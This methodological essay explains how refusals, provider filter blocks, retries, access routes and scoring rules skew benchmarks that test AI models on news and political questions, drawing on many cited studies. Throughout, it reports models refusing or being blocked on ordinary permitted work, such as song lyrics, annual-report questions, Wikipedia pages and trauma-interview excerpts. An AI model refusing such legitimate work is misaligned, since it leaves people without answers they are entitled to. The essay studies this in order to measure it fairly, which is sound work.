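All the blocks came from two questions, neither political. One asked for the last word before the second chorus of a Michael Jackson song, and the other asked for a word deleted from an American rule of evidence. On the legal question, the filter stopped Claude Sonnet 4.6 before it used any tools in some runs, and after 27 tool calls in another. The model worked through the task differently in each run, which may be why some blocks cleared.

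Retries can greatly increase the number of items a model appears to answer. Suppose a filter has an 80% chance of blocking each attempt at a sensitive item, independently of earlier attempts. Out of 100 such items, the model answers about 20 with one attempt per item and about 67 with up to five. If one model got up to five attempts per item and another got only one, the comparison would partly measure that difference in attempts.

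The evaluator should set the retry rule before seeing any results and apply it to every model. Otherwise, the evaluator may be tempted to keep retrying a model whose score looks too low and stop once the score looks right. An evaluator can also treat models unequally by accident. Starace's Anthropic account ran out of credit twice, and the server rejected 1,446 requests. He reran the affected parts of the test, but he acknowledges that from then on failed Claude runs did not get the same retries as failed Gemini and GPT-5.5 runs.

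Retrying only missing outputs can favor models that have many of them, even if the rule is the same for every model, because a blocked item gets another chance and a wrong answer does not. Mittal avoided this by sending every item to every model three times and using the majority label. If that costs too much, a reasonable rule is to retry technical failures up to a fixed number of times and record the first refusal or block as final. The evaluator can then repeat a sample of the refused and blocked items to estimate how many would be answered on another attempt, and report that figure separately.

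Two other kinds of retry change what the benchmark measures. Rerunning a cut-off reply with a higher limit or less reasoning tests the model under a new setting, as with Potash's Gemini games. Anthropic advises developers to retry a "refusal" on a fallback model. This makes sense in a product, but in a benchmark it would credit one model with another's answer, so the evaluator should make sure no software does it automatically.

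### Phrase lists, model judges and hand checks

The codes identify blocks and cut-offs, but refusals can be found only in the text of the replies. The easiest method is to search for typical phrases such as "I cannot". Mittal used a list of 48 phrases, counted replies under 30 characters as refusals, and had a second model judge longer replies that mixed refusal phrases with substantial content. In a small pilot, the phrase search and a model judge agreed more than 85 percent of the time. That is modest agreement between two automatic methods, and it doesn't show that either was right.

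The rule about short replies would flag correct answers on a multiple-choice news benchmark, where the right reply may be the single letter B. A phrase search would also flag a good summary that quotes a minister saying "I cannot accept this result". Running the parser first avoids the problem with single letters, but written summaries still need another check.

Phrase lists also go out of date. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful requests to 16 models and classified how the models declined. OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024 apologized in more than 90 percent of their refusals. By early 2026 the figure was between 0 and 4 percent. A list built around "I'm sorry" would find most refusals by the older models and almost none by the newer ones, which would make the newer models look more willing to answer. About a tenth of refusals did not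 directly state that the model would not do the task. In one bias audit, the search missed refusals because they used a typographic apostrophe.

Model judges do better. Li and colleagues compared GPT-5.5's labels with human ones on 100 replies, and 95 matched. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.857. Claude Opus 4.8 did about as well, with a kappa of 0.848. With only 100 replies, GPT-5.5's true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 11 percent.

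An error rate of 5 percent is tolerable when most replies are refusals, as they were in that test, but much more serious when refusals are rare. Suppose a model returns 1,000 replies, 20 of them refusals, and the judge gets 5 percent of each kind wrong. It finds 19 of the refusals but also flags 49 ordinary answers, so about seven in ten of its flags are false. The judge may make fewer errors on news questions, because plain answers to them are probably easier to judge than replies to harmful requests. Even so, it makes sense to send the judge only the replies that the parser could not read.

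Accuracy also varies by language. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a test by government AI safety institutes and partner bodies in ten languages. The model judge and the human reviewers disagreed on 18.9 percent of labels in Japanese, 15.0 percent in Telugu and 10.6 percent in Mandarin. These figures include labels for whether a reply was safe, so they don't measure refusal detection alone. The reviewers also found that models tended to avoid direct rejections in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, and that some Cantonese replies offered a harmless alternative without declining. A phrase list or a judge tested only in English could miss such refusals.

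A judge may also favor its own model. When Potash had three models check the answers in the guessing game, GPT-5.6 Sol found errors in 7 of its own games, while the other two judges found errors in 15 and 11 of them. The task was different, but the result is a good reason to use a judge that isn't one of the models being compared.

The model judging the replies can also refuse. In the study by Li and colleagues, GPT-5.5 would not classify about 0.5 percent of the replies. That share is small, but in a news benchmark such failures would probably occur on the most sensitive items. Doubao, which refused to label most requests about organizing people in China, would be a poor judge of replies about Chinese protests. The evaluator should record a judge's refusal as a failure of the judge, not as a refusal by the tested model, and pass the reply to a second judge or a person.

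Hand checks are the standard for judging the other methods, though people also make mistakes. In the study by Li and colleagues, the two human coders had a detailed codebook and three rounds of practice, and they agreed on whether the model had complied in all 100 replies. Vij and colleagues report that reviewers sometimes changed their minds when they saw the same prompt again. Reading every reply is rarely practical, but a person can read all the suspected refusals to find false alarms and a random sample of the other replies to look for refusals that the method missed.

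Partial answers are the hardest to label. Li and colleagues found that 4 percent of replies delivered part of what the user had asked for. They labeled each reply by what it delivered and ignored any stated refusal, since models sometimes state a refusal and then do the task. By this rule, a multiple-choice reply that gives a letter is an answer, whatever else the model declines to discuss. A summary that reports the shooting but declines to repeat the president's accusation is a partial answer. It should get that label and then be scored normally, losing credit for the missing fact.

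The same rule helps when a model gives a warning and then a full answer. In Vij and colleagues' test, this pattern was the most common reason the judge and the human reviewers disagreed. The reviewers also added a "not applicable" label for edge cases, and a news benchmark needs the same option for gibberish and off-topic replies.

Some partial answers will remain debatable. Mittal calculated the results with partial answers treated both strictly and leniently, and no score changed by more than 0.008 on a scale from 0 to 1. The same check on a news benchmark takes little extra work once partial answers have their own label. Readers need to know if the ranking depends on how partial answers are counted.

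## Why the access route and date belong in the result

Even a carefully checked refusal rate describes a model's behavior through one access route at one time. The access route is the exact endpoint, reseller or chat interface through which an evaluator calls the model. An endpoint is the address that receives the requests, and a reseller is a company that sells access to models it did not develop. Many benchmarks mix routes within one table. *SlopBench* (2026), a test of repetitive AI writing, called 11 of its 18 models through the developer's own API, six through resellers and one through a custom endpoint. The models at the top and bottom of the ranking were both called through resellers.

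### The same questions through a reseller

Jan Spörer's company-filings benchmark, *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?*, shows how much the access route can matter. It tested twenty models on 2,967 questions about 495 annual reports. For each question, every model received the same five passages, which a search program had picked from the report. The eight models from Chinese providers made 23,736 attempts, and the 18 refusals among them, mentioned earlier, were all provider blocks. No model from outside China refused a question.

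DeepSeek's filter accounted for 15 of the 18 blocks. It blocked the same five questions for each of three DeepSeek models. The questions were about ordinary financial matters, such as revenue growth, at Kweichow Moutai, a state-owned company whose annual report quotes a speech by Xi Jinping. The other three blocks were on GLM 5, from Z.ai. Two resulted from Ralph Lauren's mention of the Hong Kong protests. Spörer found no trigger for the third, which concerned the Thai company PTT.

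The 18 do not include Kimi K2.6. Moonshot, Kimi's maker, rejected 20 questions on its own endpoint as "high risk". Eight were about Kweichow Moutai, four about a Chinese state-owned bank, two about Ralph Lauren and six about Nintendo, whose report contained nothing politically sensitive. Spörer then sent the same 20 requests through a reseller, NanoGPT, and received answers to all of them, although he says NanoGPT passes requests to Moonshot's own systems. The most likely explanation is a filter that applies to Moonshot's direct customers but not to the reseller's traffic. Timing could also have contributed, since Potash found Moonshot's filter inconsistent. Sending the 20 questions to Moonshot again on another day would have helped to distinguish between these explanations.

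The other three Chinese models had no blocks, but Spörer reached them only through resellers. His published overall rate of 0.08 percent therefore combines results from resellers with results from the makers' own endpoints. On the makers' endpoints alone, 38 of about 14,300 questions were blocked, or roughly 0.27 percent, which is more than three times the overall rate.

A model accessed through a reseller may still be filtered. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a test about Taiwan's sovereignty. Sensitive prompts sent to Qwen3 Max through the reseller OpenRouter returned HTTP 400 errors, which the researchers attribute to filtering on the server. Spörer used the same model through the same reseller and saw no blocks, but his material was far less political, which may fully explain the different result.

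Spörer stored the reseller's 20 answers as Kimi's results and reported the blocks separately. This made little difference to the ranking. Kimi came third with an accuracy of 83.5 percent, calculated on the 2,392 questions for which the search had found enough of the report. Counting the 20 blocked questions as wrong would lower this by at most 0.8 points, if all of them were among the 2,392 and Kimi had answered them all correctly. Kimi would still be ahead of GLM 5, which scored 82.0 percent, but it could fall just below the human baseline of 82.8 percent.

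A stronger objection is that Spörer treated the models unequally. He kept the blocks for DeepSeek and GLM 5 in the data, although resellers offer those models too. Because he disclosed the substitution for Kimi, readers can allow for it. Had he stored the substitute answers without comment, Kimi would have appeared never to be blocked, although its maker's endpoint had rejected more questions than any other in the study.

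Blocks are much more common on openly political material. *InfoOps Bench* (2026), which tests whether models will help with influence campaigns, included 50 factually grounded claims critical of China. Moonshot's API blocked 55 of the 200 Kimi K3 prompts based on these claims. The model's compliance was 64 percentage points lower on these claims than on other political content. Even if Kimi would have complied with every blocked prompt, the blocks could explain only about 28 of those points. Testing through a reseller without the filter would therefore probably recover less than half of the loss.

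Much of the rest is probably the model's own behavior, which changing the access route won't remove. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* points out that restrictions trained into a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, are present in every copy.

### A local copy and a chat window

DeepSeek publishes its weights, so researchers can run a copy on their own machines and compare it with the hosted version. *There is No War in Ba Sing Se*, presented by Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues in February 2026, makes this comparison as part of a study of 15 models and more than 700,000 replies. It sorts the replies into hard moderation, which is a complete refusal or a policy error, and soft moderation. Soft moderation includes evasions, heavy disclaimers, false statements and even replies that argue with a hateful remark, so the soft rates are not refusal rates.

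Complete refusals were about as common on DeepSeek's API (3.5 percent) as on the local copy (4 percent). Soft moderation was more common on the API, at 26.8 percent compared with 23.2 percent. The paper's abstract states the opposite, but its results section and appendix both give the API the higher rate. The gap was much larger for statements about religion in China, where the API moderated 41.4 percent of replies and the local copy about 24 percent. An evaluator who ran DeepSeek locally to avoid the API's filters would still see refusals, but might get quite different replies on Chinese topics.

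Most people use a chat interface, while most evaluators use an API. To compare the two, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Standards*, sent 100 sensitive statements to Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 both ways, from California within one week of October 2025. They started a new conversation for each statement. Two human annotators and two model judges decided which reply in each pair was more moderated. The table gives these decisions as numbers of pairs out of 100. In the remaining pairs, the judges saw no difference in moderation or reached no decision.

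| Judge | Gemini: chat more moderated | Gemini: API more moderated | ChatGPT: chat more moderated | ChatGPT: API more moderated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 6 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 18 | 9 | 18 | 13 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42 | 6 | 78 | 5 |

The researchers conclude that chat interfaces are consistently more restrictive. Chat is more restrictive in all three rows, but the human annotators found a difference of only two pairs for each model, which could easily be chance. Claude's counts were much larger but agreed poorly with the human judgments. A fourth judge, a classifier that rated each reply separately, labeled 86 percent of ChatGPT's chat replies as moderated and 26 percent of its API replies. For Gemini, the API rate was higher, at 89 percent compared with 78 percent for chat.

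The difference in reply length is firmer evidence that the chat and API interfaces are not interchangeable. Gemini's API replies were on average 34 percent longer than its chat replies, while ChatGPT's chat replies were about twice as long as its API replies. Results from chatbot audits, such as NewsGuard's, therefore cannot simply replace refusal rates measured on an API, or vice versa.

### Location and language

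In their larger study, Lipphardt and colleagues also queried the hosted models through virtual private networks, so that requests appeared to come from 12 different countries. Russia had the highest moderation rate, at 33.0 percent compared with an average of 29.8 percent. But OpenAI's and Google's models were unavailable there, so the Russian figure came only from DeepSeek, Claude and Grok. Claude 3.5 Haiku had the highest overall moderation rate in the study and GPT-4.1 the lowest. The absence of OpenAI's models might therefore explain Russia's high rate, even if location had no effect.

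It is fairer to compare the same model across locations. Gemini 2.5 Flash moderated over 50 percent of its replies to statements about German politics when the requests came from India, about 35 percent when they came from Germany and about 29 percent from Brazil. Location may not be the only cause of these large gaps, because data collection took about three months and the researchers did not repeat queries to measure chance variation. For an evaluator, the relevant location is where the requests leave from, which may be a rented server in another country.

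The effect of language depended on the kind of moderation. German prompts had the highest rate of complete refusals, 13.3 percent, while Zulu prompts had the highest rate of soft moderation, 24.9 percent. An evaluator who counted only complete refusals would therefore identify a different language as the most moderated than one who also counted evasions.

The prompt language can reverse a Chinese model's result on a whole subject. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) reports that GLM-Z1 gave detailed and accurate answers to all 32 English questions about subjects sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party, including Tiananmen. When asked in Chinese, it refused the questions on Tiananmen, censorship and Hong Kong. Six of eight models that had answered factually in English refused or steered the answer when the researchers asked in Chinese.

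### Refusals that change within weeks

The best evidence on timing comes from *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*. About every two weeks from July to September 2025, the researchers asked OpenAI's and DeepSeek's models to repeat the text of 3,121 Wikipedia pages. They used the same version of each page every time, so edits to the pages could not explain changes in refusals. Averaged over the period, refusal rates were low, from 1.2 percent for GPT-5 to 3.9 percent for GPT-4.1.

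Refusal rates on some topics changed abruptly. GPT-4.1 refused 20 percent of the pages on Israel's global image on August 18 and 60 percent on September 1, while GPT-5's refusals on Israel did not increase. In the first week of September, GPT-5 went from refusing no pages on abortion to refusing 20 percent. OpenAI had announced neither change. Metaxa, who also worked on the audit, and Engler report in *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* (2026) that GPT-5's abortion refusals were back to their earlier level a week later. A benchmark run in the first week of September would therefore have recorded a refusal rate on abortion that was soon out of date.

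However, the percentages are based on few pages. The researchers chose about ten for each topic, and the rise on abortion came from only two. To test whether such changes could be chance, they sent several prompts to GPT-4.1 another 100 times each. The model always refused "History of abortion" and never refused "Skilled worker", an unrelated page. It refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, although it had not refused that page before. A single run can therefore miss a refusal that happens three times out of four, and a difference of one or two pages between dates may be chance.

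Over the whole period, GPT-4.1 answered 173 pages on some dates and refused them on others, compared with 62 for GPT-5 and only 7 for DeepSeek in English. DeepSeek's refusals were more predictable, but its treatment of a topic could still change. In an early test in February 2025, it refused to repeat a passage about Taiwan in English, Chinese, Spanish and French, but not in Russian. When asked in English in April, it instead wrote its own text, which called Taiwan an "inalienable part of China". This would look like an improvement in a count of refusals, even though the model still had not repeated the passage.

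### What to record and when to run

Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, argue that a model's name is not enough to identify a hosted model. They also define it by its version, provider, technical interface and time of measurement. They work for a company that measures and routes such services, and they collected no data on refusals, but the evidence above supports applying their definition to refusal rates. At a minimum, an evaluator should name the endpoint or reseller, the model version, the location of the requests, the language of the prompts, and the first and last dates of the run. Storing the route with every reply, as *SlopBench* does, also reveals changes made during a run.

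A result should give the identifier sent to the API, preferably a dated one, along with the model's name. Spörer lists DeepSeek V3.1 and V3.2 as separate models, but he reached both through "deepseek-chat", a name that DeepSeek can point at a new version at any time. He could not verify from the provider's logs which version either run had used. Readers can tell only from his list of identifiers that the model he calls Gemini 3 Pro was "gemini-3.1-pro-preview".

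Evaluators should test all the models in a comparison over the same period. If one model answers in July and another in September, a change in a provider's policy can look like a difference between models. The simplest safeguard is to send each item to all the models on the same day, in random order. When that is impossible, evaluators can send a small fixed set of sensitive items several times at both the start and the end of the run, which shows whether refusals changed by more than chance in between.

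If no items are blocked when a model is tested through a reseller, the result applies only to that reseller and those items. It is no evidence that the maker's endpoint would also let the items through. To find out, the evaluator has to send at least the most sensitive items directly to the maker's endpoint.

### Filling gaps through a second route

When one access route blocks an item and another returns an answer, the evaluator has to choose between filling the gap and collecting every answer through the same route. The case for switching routes is strongest when the benchmark is meant to measure how well a model reads, because the second route may supply the missing answer for a few cents.

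But using a reseller may also change the score. *Token Arena* (2026) compared 19 endpoints serving the same open model, gpt-oss-120B. Their scores on a mathematics test differed by up to 12.5 percentage points, mainly because some endpoints ran faster versions with less numerical precision. No comparable figure exists for news questions, and the gap may be smaller there. Still, an evaluator who uses a reseller to fill in missing political answers may be testing a weaker copy of the model on the questions of most interest. Resellers can also apply their own default settings and handle the evaluator's instructions differently.

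Switching access routes only for blocked items favors the models with the most blocks, just as retrying only those items does. Filling in the answers this way also hides the blocks from anyone who plans to use the maker's API and needs to know about them.

The better default is to keep the original route for the main result, record blocked items as missing outputs, and report answers from the second route separately. The evaluator should also send a random sample of the items answered through the first route through the second. If scores on that sample are about the same through both routes, the extra answers are reasonable evidence of what the model can do; otherwise, the two sets of answers cannot simply be combined.

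An evaluator who mainly wants to compare models, not services, can avoid most of this by testing the candidate routes on a few sensitive items before the full run. The evaluator can then send all of a model's items through a route that didn't block the sensitive ones. If the model's weights are published, running a local copy removes the provider's filter entirely, though the model's own refusals will remain.

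## How refusing models and items disappear from published tables

Even with a well-chosen access route, some outputs will usually be missing, and evaluators have to deal with them before computing any score. They may leave out the whole model, drop only the items it did not answer, or record each refusal as if it were an answer. Any of these can be reasonable, but the finished table may look as if every model had answered everything. An omitted model may leave no trace at all, which is probably one reason well-documented cases are scarce. One of the clearest comes from a study of election polls.

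### Missing for Harris but not for Trump

*Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (Parikh, Cen and Podimata, 2026) tested whether models could predict how Americans would rate the 2024 presidential candidates. The researchers used a public dataset of questions put to about a dozen systems almost daily during the campaign. One question asked what percentages of voters in an exit poll would view Kamala Harris favorably or unfavorably, and another asked the same about Donald Trump. The researchers compared the answers with five polls.

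Several systems gave no usable percentages. Parikh and colleagues left GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 Pro and a plain Google search out of the charts for both candidates. They left Claude 3 Haiku out of only the Harris charts, because it predicted Trump's ratings but declined to predict Harris's. One of its refusals said it aimed to avoid "making partisan predictions".

The paper names every excluded system, quotes a typical refusal, and warns that the remaining models may be the ones most likely to make confident forecasts. However, the researchers also excluded systems whose replies did not fit their answer categories, and they do not specify whether GPT-4 was excluded for that reason or for refusing. They also do not report how often each system refused. The captions of the Harris and Trump charts both give nine models, although the lists of exclusions imply that the Trump chart should have one more.

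The abstract does not mention these exclusions. It states that "all models" overpredicted Harris's favorability, by 10 to 40 percent, but the evidence covers only the models that gave usable predictions. An excluded model could have been an exception. Gemini is the most interesting candidate, because a version with internet access did answer and was one of the two least biased on Harris. The researchers conclude that internet access alone did not correct the bias, but they could not compare Gemini with and without it, and Gemini might have been the one model it helped.

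The finding that the models' predictions were closer together for Trump than for Harris holds up better. The highest and lowest average predictions for Trump were only about 10 points apart. If Haiku had answered on Harris, its predictions could only have widened the range for Harris or left it unchanged, so its absence cannot explain the difference.

Leaving a model out of a chart is defensible when it never gives a number, because there is nothing to plot. But any claim based on the chart must then be limited to the models that answered.

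### A model removed from one analysis

In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) removed a model that had answered more than half of its prompts. They were testing whether models shift their political answers toward the user's views. In one experiment, each prompt gave a short biography of the user, followed by a survey question to be answered on a five-point scale. The 2,700 biographies varied the user's ideology, race, gender, age and education. For each model, the researchers measured the gap between its average ratings for liberal and conservative users.

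Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave a usable rating for only 59 percent of these prompts, even after retries. Most of the other replies could not be parsed because they gave an overview of the issue and never stated a rating. Raising the output limit from 15 tokens to 150 in a test made no difference, so the short limit was not the cause. More ratings were missing for conservative users (47 percent) than for liberal ones (37 percent).

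When ratings are missing unevenly, the two averages are based on partly different questions and users, which can distort the gap between them. The researchers calculated this gap in two ways. The complete-case estimate uses every usable rating. The matched estimate uses a question only if the model rated it for both the liberal and the conservative version of the same user.

| Model | Usable ratings | Complete-case gap | Matched gap |
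|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 100% | 1.47 | 1.47 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 93% | 1.12 | 1.08 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 59% | 1.06 | 0.90 |
| Command A | 99% | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 100% | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 88% | 0.61 | 0.58 |

Matching lowered Gemini's gap by 0.16 points and the other models' gaps by no more than about 0.04. The matched figure still covers only the cases in which Gemini rated both versions, which, given its response rates, could be anywhere from 16 to 53 percent of the total. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues decided that matching could not solve the problem and removed Gemini from all analyses of the biographies. They kept it in the study's other two experiments, where at least 97 percent of its replies were usable.

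This exclusion is easy to defend because it affects only the analysis with the missing data, and an appendix gives both of the estimates that the researchers chose not to rely on. In the main text, they also limit their claim about liberal users to "every model with sufficient biography coverage". But readers who look only at the chart of results won't know why Gemini is absent. Falcon 3 10B is also missing from that chart, but because it ran so slowly that only 4 percent of its prompts were finished.

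Some researchers exclude whole runs by a fixed rule. In its supplementary tests, *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) discarded any run with a provider error, which keeps an empty account or exhausted quota from being mistaken for a model's behavior. The rule would work badly for political news, because a provider's filter can also return an error when it blocks an item. If a filter had a 1 percent chance of blocking each item independently, only about one in twenty runs of 300 items would finish without a block. After a blocked run, an evaluator would either drop the model from the table or repeat the run until the filter happened to block nothing, and publish that run.

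### Refused passages in interviews with survivors

Deleting only the unanswered items keeps the model in the table, but its score then covers less material than readers may assume. In *Can LLMs Understand the Impact of Trauma?*, Zhu, Stringfield and colleagues (2026) studied interviews with 21 Black men who had survived firearm violence. They asked two small Llama models to list the themes in each interview, usually giving them short excerpts, and compared the results with human coders' themes. The models ran on university servers, so the refusals came from the models, not from a provider's filter.

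The models refused 44 percent of the requests on average, with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. Up to 65 percent of some men's experiences were lost. The most common reason the models gave was the description of the shooting itself, which they often described as too graphic. They also often refused passages about race and sexual activity, which the original interviews were designed to study.

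The main results table does not include the refusals. It shows that the best run of each model captured all 11 themes on the human coders' final list. From the table alone, a reader would conclude that the models had worked through all the interviews and missed nothing important. But Zhu and colleagues warn of "substantial narrative erasure" in their abstract and give the refusal rate in a separate section.

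They also found almost no correlation between a run's refusal rate and its scores, more likely because the measure could hardly detect the lost material than because the refusals did little harm. A human coder's theme counted as captured if any machine-generated theme, from any interview, resembled it closely enough. The smaller model's best run produced 2,997 themes, only 9 percent of which matched any the human coders had found. With so much output, a model could refuse one man's account of being shot and still capture the theme from another man's. Scoring each interview separately would have been more likely to reveal the loss.

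Deleting refused passages is therefore defensible when the aim is to find which themes occur somewhere in a large collection, but much harder to defend when it is to measure how common a theme is or describe what happened to each person. Similarly, a list of the subjects in a week's news might still be complete without several articles about a massacre, but a test of whether a model understands each article would be incomplete.

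### Deletions that nobody chose

Scoring software can drop items without anyone deciding that it should. In *ReactionBench* (2026), which tests how well models predict people's reactions to videos, Gemini left nine of its 200 written explanations empty. The scoring program skipped empty text, so Gemini's average covered only the other 191. The researchers reported this and added a comparison limited to the 191 items that every model had completed.

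*SlopBench* likewise averages over whatever outputs are available, and only 232 (1.15 percent) are missing. But 77 of those are among the 270 replies expected from GPT-5.6 Luna in the workplace-chat category. Its score there leaves out more than a quarter of its replies, including every reply to six of the 27 scenarios. When the researchers rescored using only scenarios that all 18 models had completed, seven models in the middle of the ranking changed places. Each stayed within its published range of plausible ranks, and the top and bottom of the ranking did not change.

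*AusClinBench* (2026), a test of models on Australian clinical policy, excluded 38 of 7,952 results and briefly explains each exclusion. An outdated clause in one item caused 28 of them. The other ten were six unparseable replies, three timeouts and one request over a rate limit. The benchmark also names two models left out of its table: Gemma 4 31B, for which every call failed, and Qwen 3.8 27B, which returned 67 empty replies out of 284. Deleting the 38 results is easy to defend because the models in the table have so few missing results, and most of the causes were unrelated to how a model handled the question.

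### Refusals recorded as answers

Recoding gives a missing output a label or value that the model never supplied, so the table shows no gap. Selvanayagam and Kurti (2025), in *Is GPT-4o mini Blinded by its Own Safety Filters?*, asked the model to label 500 memes as hateful or not hateful. Of the 487 results they could process, 144 were refusals, with wording such as "I'm sorry, I can't assist with that." They report in an appendix that they recorded all 144 as "hateful", assuming that hateful content had triggered the safety filters.

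The main text gives a different account. It bases the performance figures on the 343 replies that were not refusals, and the table of outcomes has the heading "Excluding Refusals". But the numbers in that table add up to 487:

| | Labeled not hateful | Labeled hateful |
|---|---|---|
| Memes that were not hateful | 258 | 104 |
| Hateful memes | 12 | 113 |

The total suggests that the table includes the refusals. If so, the appendix's rule puts all 144 of them in the right-hand column, and GPT-4o mini would have labeled only 73 of the 217 memes there as hateful. A reader who saw only the table would conclude that the model is quick to call memes hateful, and the researchers themselves suggest that it flags content aggressively.

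The assumption behind the rule is also wrong. The right-hand column contains only 113 hateful memes, so at least 31 of the 144 refusals must have been for memes that were not hateful. The researchers give the example of a harmless meme captioned "indians evolution after 15august1947", which refers to the date of India's independence. The model refused it, and the rule wrongly counted that refusal as a judgment that the meme was hateful.

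Recoding also made the model look better at catching hateful memes. The table implies that the model caught 90 percent of them, but among the memes it actually labeled, it caught at most 86 percent. The table does not show how many of the model's 73 "hateful" labels were correct, and it could be anywhere from none to all of them.

The rule would make sense for a platform that removes every post its model refuses to judge. A refusal and a "hateful" label would then have the same effect, and the score would measure the platform's moderation system rather than the model's understanding of memes. A similar problem could arise in a news benchmark with the answer option "the report does not say". An evaluator who recorded refusals under that option would give the model credit whenever that option was the correct answer.

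Safety testers can instead keep blocked prompts in the results without stating a rule for counting them. *Early External Safety Testing of OpenAI's o3-mini* (2025) counted unsafe replies and found fewer from o3-mini than from OpenAI's older models. But OpenAI's API had blocked many of the test prompts for violating its usage policy, so the model apparently never received them. Each block had the same effect on the count as a safe answer. The researchers point this out and suggest that the whole o3-mini system might be safer. That is a reasonable reading, but the test provides weaker evidence about the model itself.

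The most common form of recoding is to score missing outputs as zero. *The LALA Benchmark* (2026), which tests literary and linguistic analysis, reports scoring all 41 blank replies in its main run as zero. In a separate run, safety guardrails caused 47 failures by Claude Fable 5. A reader who saw a zero for one of those questions would naturally assume the model had analyzed the text badly.

Recoding is least risky when it is used to check a main result that was calculated without it. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues recalculated Claude Haiku 5.5's gap with every missing rating set to neutral. The gap fell from 0.61 to 0.55, so that assumption made little difference.

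### Ranks, averages and claims that open models win

Leaving a model out of a table moves every model below it up a place and changes its group's average, although no model's performance has changed. Suppose three commercial models answer 92, 84 and 80 percent of all the items in a news benchmark correctly, and three open-weight models answer 88, 82 and 79 percent correctly. The best commercial model refused 5 percent of the items, which were already counted as wrong in its score, and the researchers drop it for being incomplete. An open-weight model is now in first place, and the commercial average falls from about 85 to 82 percent, below the open-weight average of 83. The researchers could then report that open-weight models did better, although the best model they tested was commercial.

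In the biography experiment, removing Gemini had a similar effect on the comparison between open-weight and closed models. The two remaining closed models have gaps of 0.61 and 0.68, while the open-weight models' gaps range from 0.83 to 1.48. A reader could easily infer that closed models adapt less to a user's politics than any open-weight model does. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues do not make that claim, and it would be undermined by Gemini's complete-case gap of 1.06 and matched gap of 0.90, which are both within the open-weight range. Including Gemini would raise the closed models' average matched gap from 0.63 to 0.72. Removing Gemini was still justified, but the two remaining closed models are too few to support a general comparison between the groups.

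A fixed cutoff for coverage does not solve this problem, because missing outputs tend to cluster by company. If Eisner had dropped every model with more than 10 percent of its puzzle answers missing, it would have excluded five of its 25 models. Four of them are Anthropic's: Claude Sonnet 5, Opus 5, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 did not have the same trouble with filters and would have remained. A comparison of companies based on the remaining models would have assessed Anthropic without four of its larger models.

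Excluding models can also favor closed ones. If a benchmark on Chinese news queries models through their makers' own endpoints and drops any model with incomplete results, provider blocks could remove DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM, which are all open-weight, and leave American commercial models at the top. Local copies of the same models might give complete results, so a table that presents this as a comparison of open and closed models would partly be comparing how the models were accessed.

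Some conclusions would hold even if a few models were dropped. *Detecting Journalistic Sourcing at Scale* (Markkula Center for Applied Ethics, 2026) tested 13 models on finding each statement attributed to a source in 43 news articles, including reports on voting rights for former felons and ballot access for transgender voters. All 13 models have scores, including reasoning models such as GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, so political news does not always force an evaluator to drop models. The best open-weight model, a version of DeepSeek V3, came eighth with 73.4 percent. An open-weight model would have ranked first only if the evaluator had excluded all seven commercial models above it.

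The report's headline claim is that only two models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reached the 80 percent that the Center considers the minimum for practical use. This claim is more fragile, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 80.01 percent and a refusal on a single article could have decided whether it passed.

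## What each scoring rule does to the ranking

An evaluator who keeps every model in the table, including those with missing answers, still has to choose whether to divide the number of correct answers by the number of usable answers or by the number of items sent. Coverage, c, is the share of items sent that received a usable answer. The answered-only score, a, is the share of usable answers that are correct. The all-items score is the share of all items sent that were answered correctly, which equals c × a. A model that answers 90 percent of a benchmark and gets 80 percent of those answers right has an all-items score of 72 percent.

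For the shared-items score, the evaluator scores each model only on the items that every compared model answered. The score therefore depends on the other models in the comparison and can't be calculated from c and a alone.

The most useful score depends on the reader. An editor who can pass declined articles to a colleague needs the answered-only score, which measures how often a model is right when it answers. An editor who needs every article processed needs the all-items score. A researcher who wants to know which model reads articles better needs the shared-items score, because it compares the models on the same articles.

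### A thousand news questions

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions about news reports, 200 of them on sensitive subjects. Model A answers every question and is right on 680 of the 800 routine ones and 120 of the 200 sensitive ones. Model B answers all the routine questions and gets 656 right, but it answers only 40 of the sensitive ones and gets 30 right. Model A gets 34 of those 40 right.

| | Model A | Model B | Ahead |
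|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 100% | 84% | |
| Answered-only score | 800 of 1,000 (80.0%) | 686 of 840 (81.7%) | B |
| All-items score | 800 of 1,000 (80.0%) | 686 of 1,000 (68.6%) | A |
| Shared-items score | 714 of 840 (85.0%) | 686 of 840 (81.7%) | A |

B leads on the answered-only score even though A did better on the routine questions and on the 40 sensitive ones that both models answered. The lead comes from the 160 questions that B declined. A got only 86 of those right (54 percent), which lowered its average from 85.0 to 80.0 percent. B's lead of 1.7 points is that 5-point drop minus the 3.3 points by which B trails on the questions both models answered.

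Publishing a separate sensitive-news score based only on answered questions would make the problem worse. B would score 75 percent and A 60 percent, so B would look much better than A on the questions B mostly declined to answer.

The all-items score can mislead in the other direction. With 84 percent coverage, B would need to get 95.2 percent of its answers right to match A. If it got 758 of its 840 answers right (90.2 percent), it would beat A by more than five points on the shared questions, but its all-items score would be only 75.8 percent, below A's 80.0. That ranking would be right for the editor who needs every article processed but wrong for the researcher.

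### 600 puzzles and two rankings

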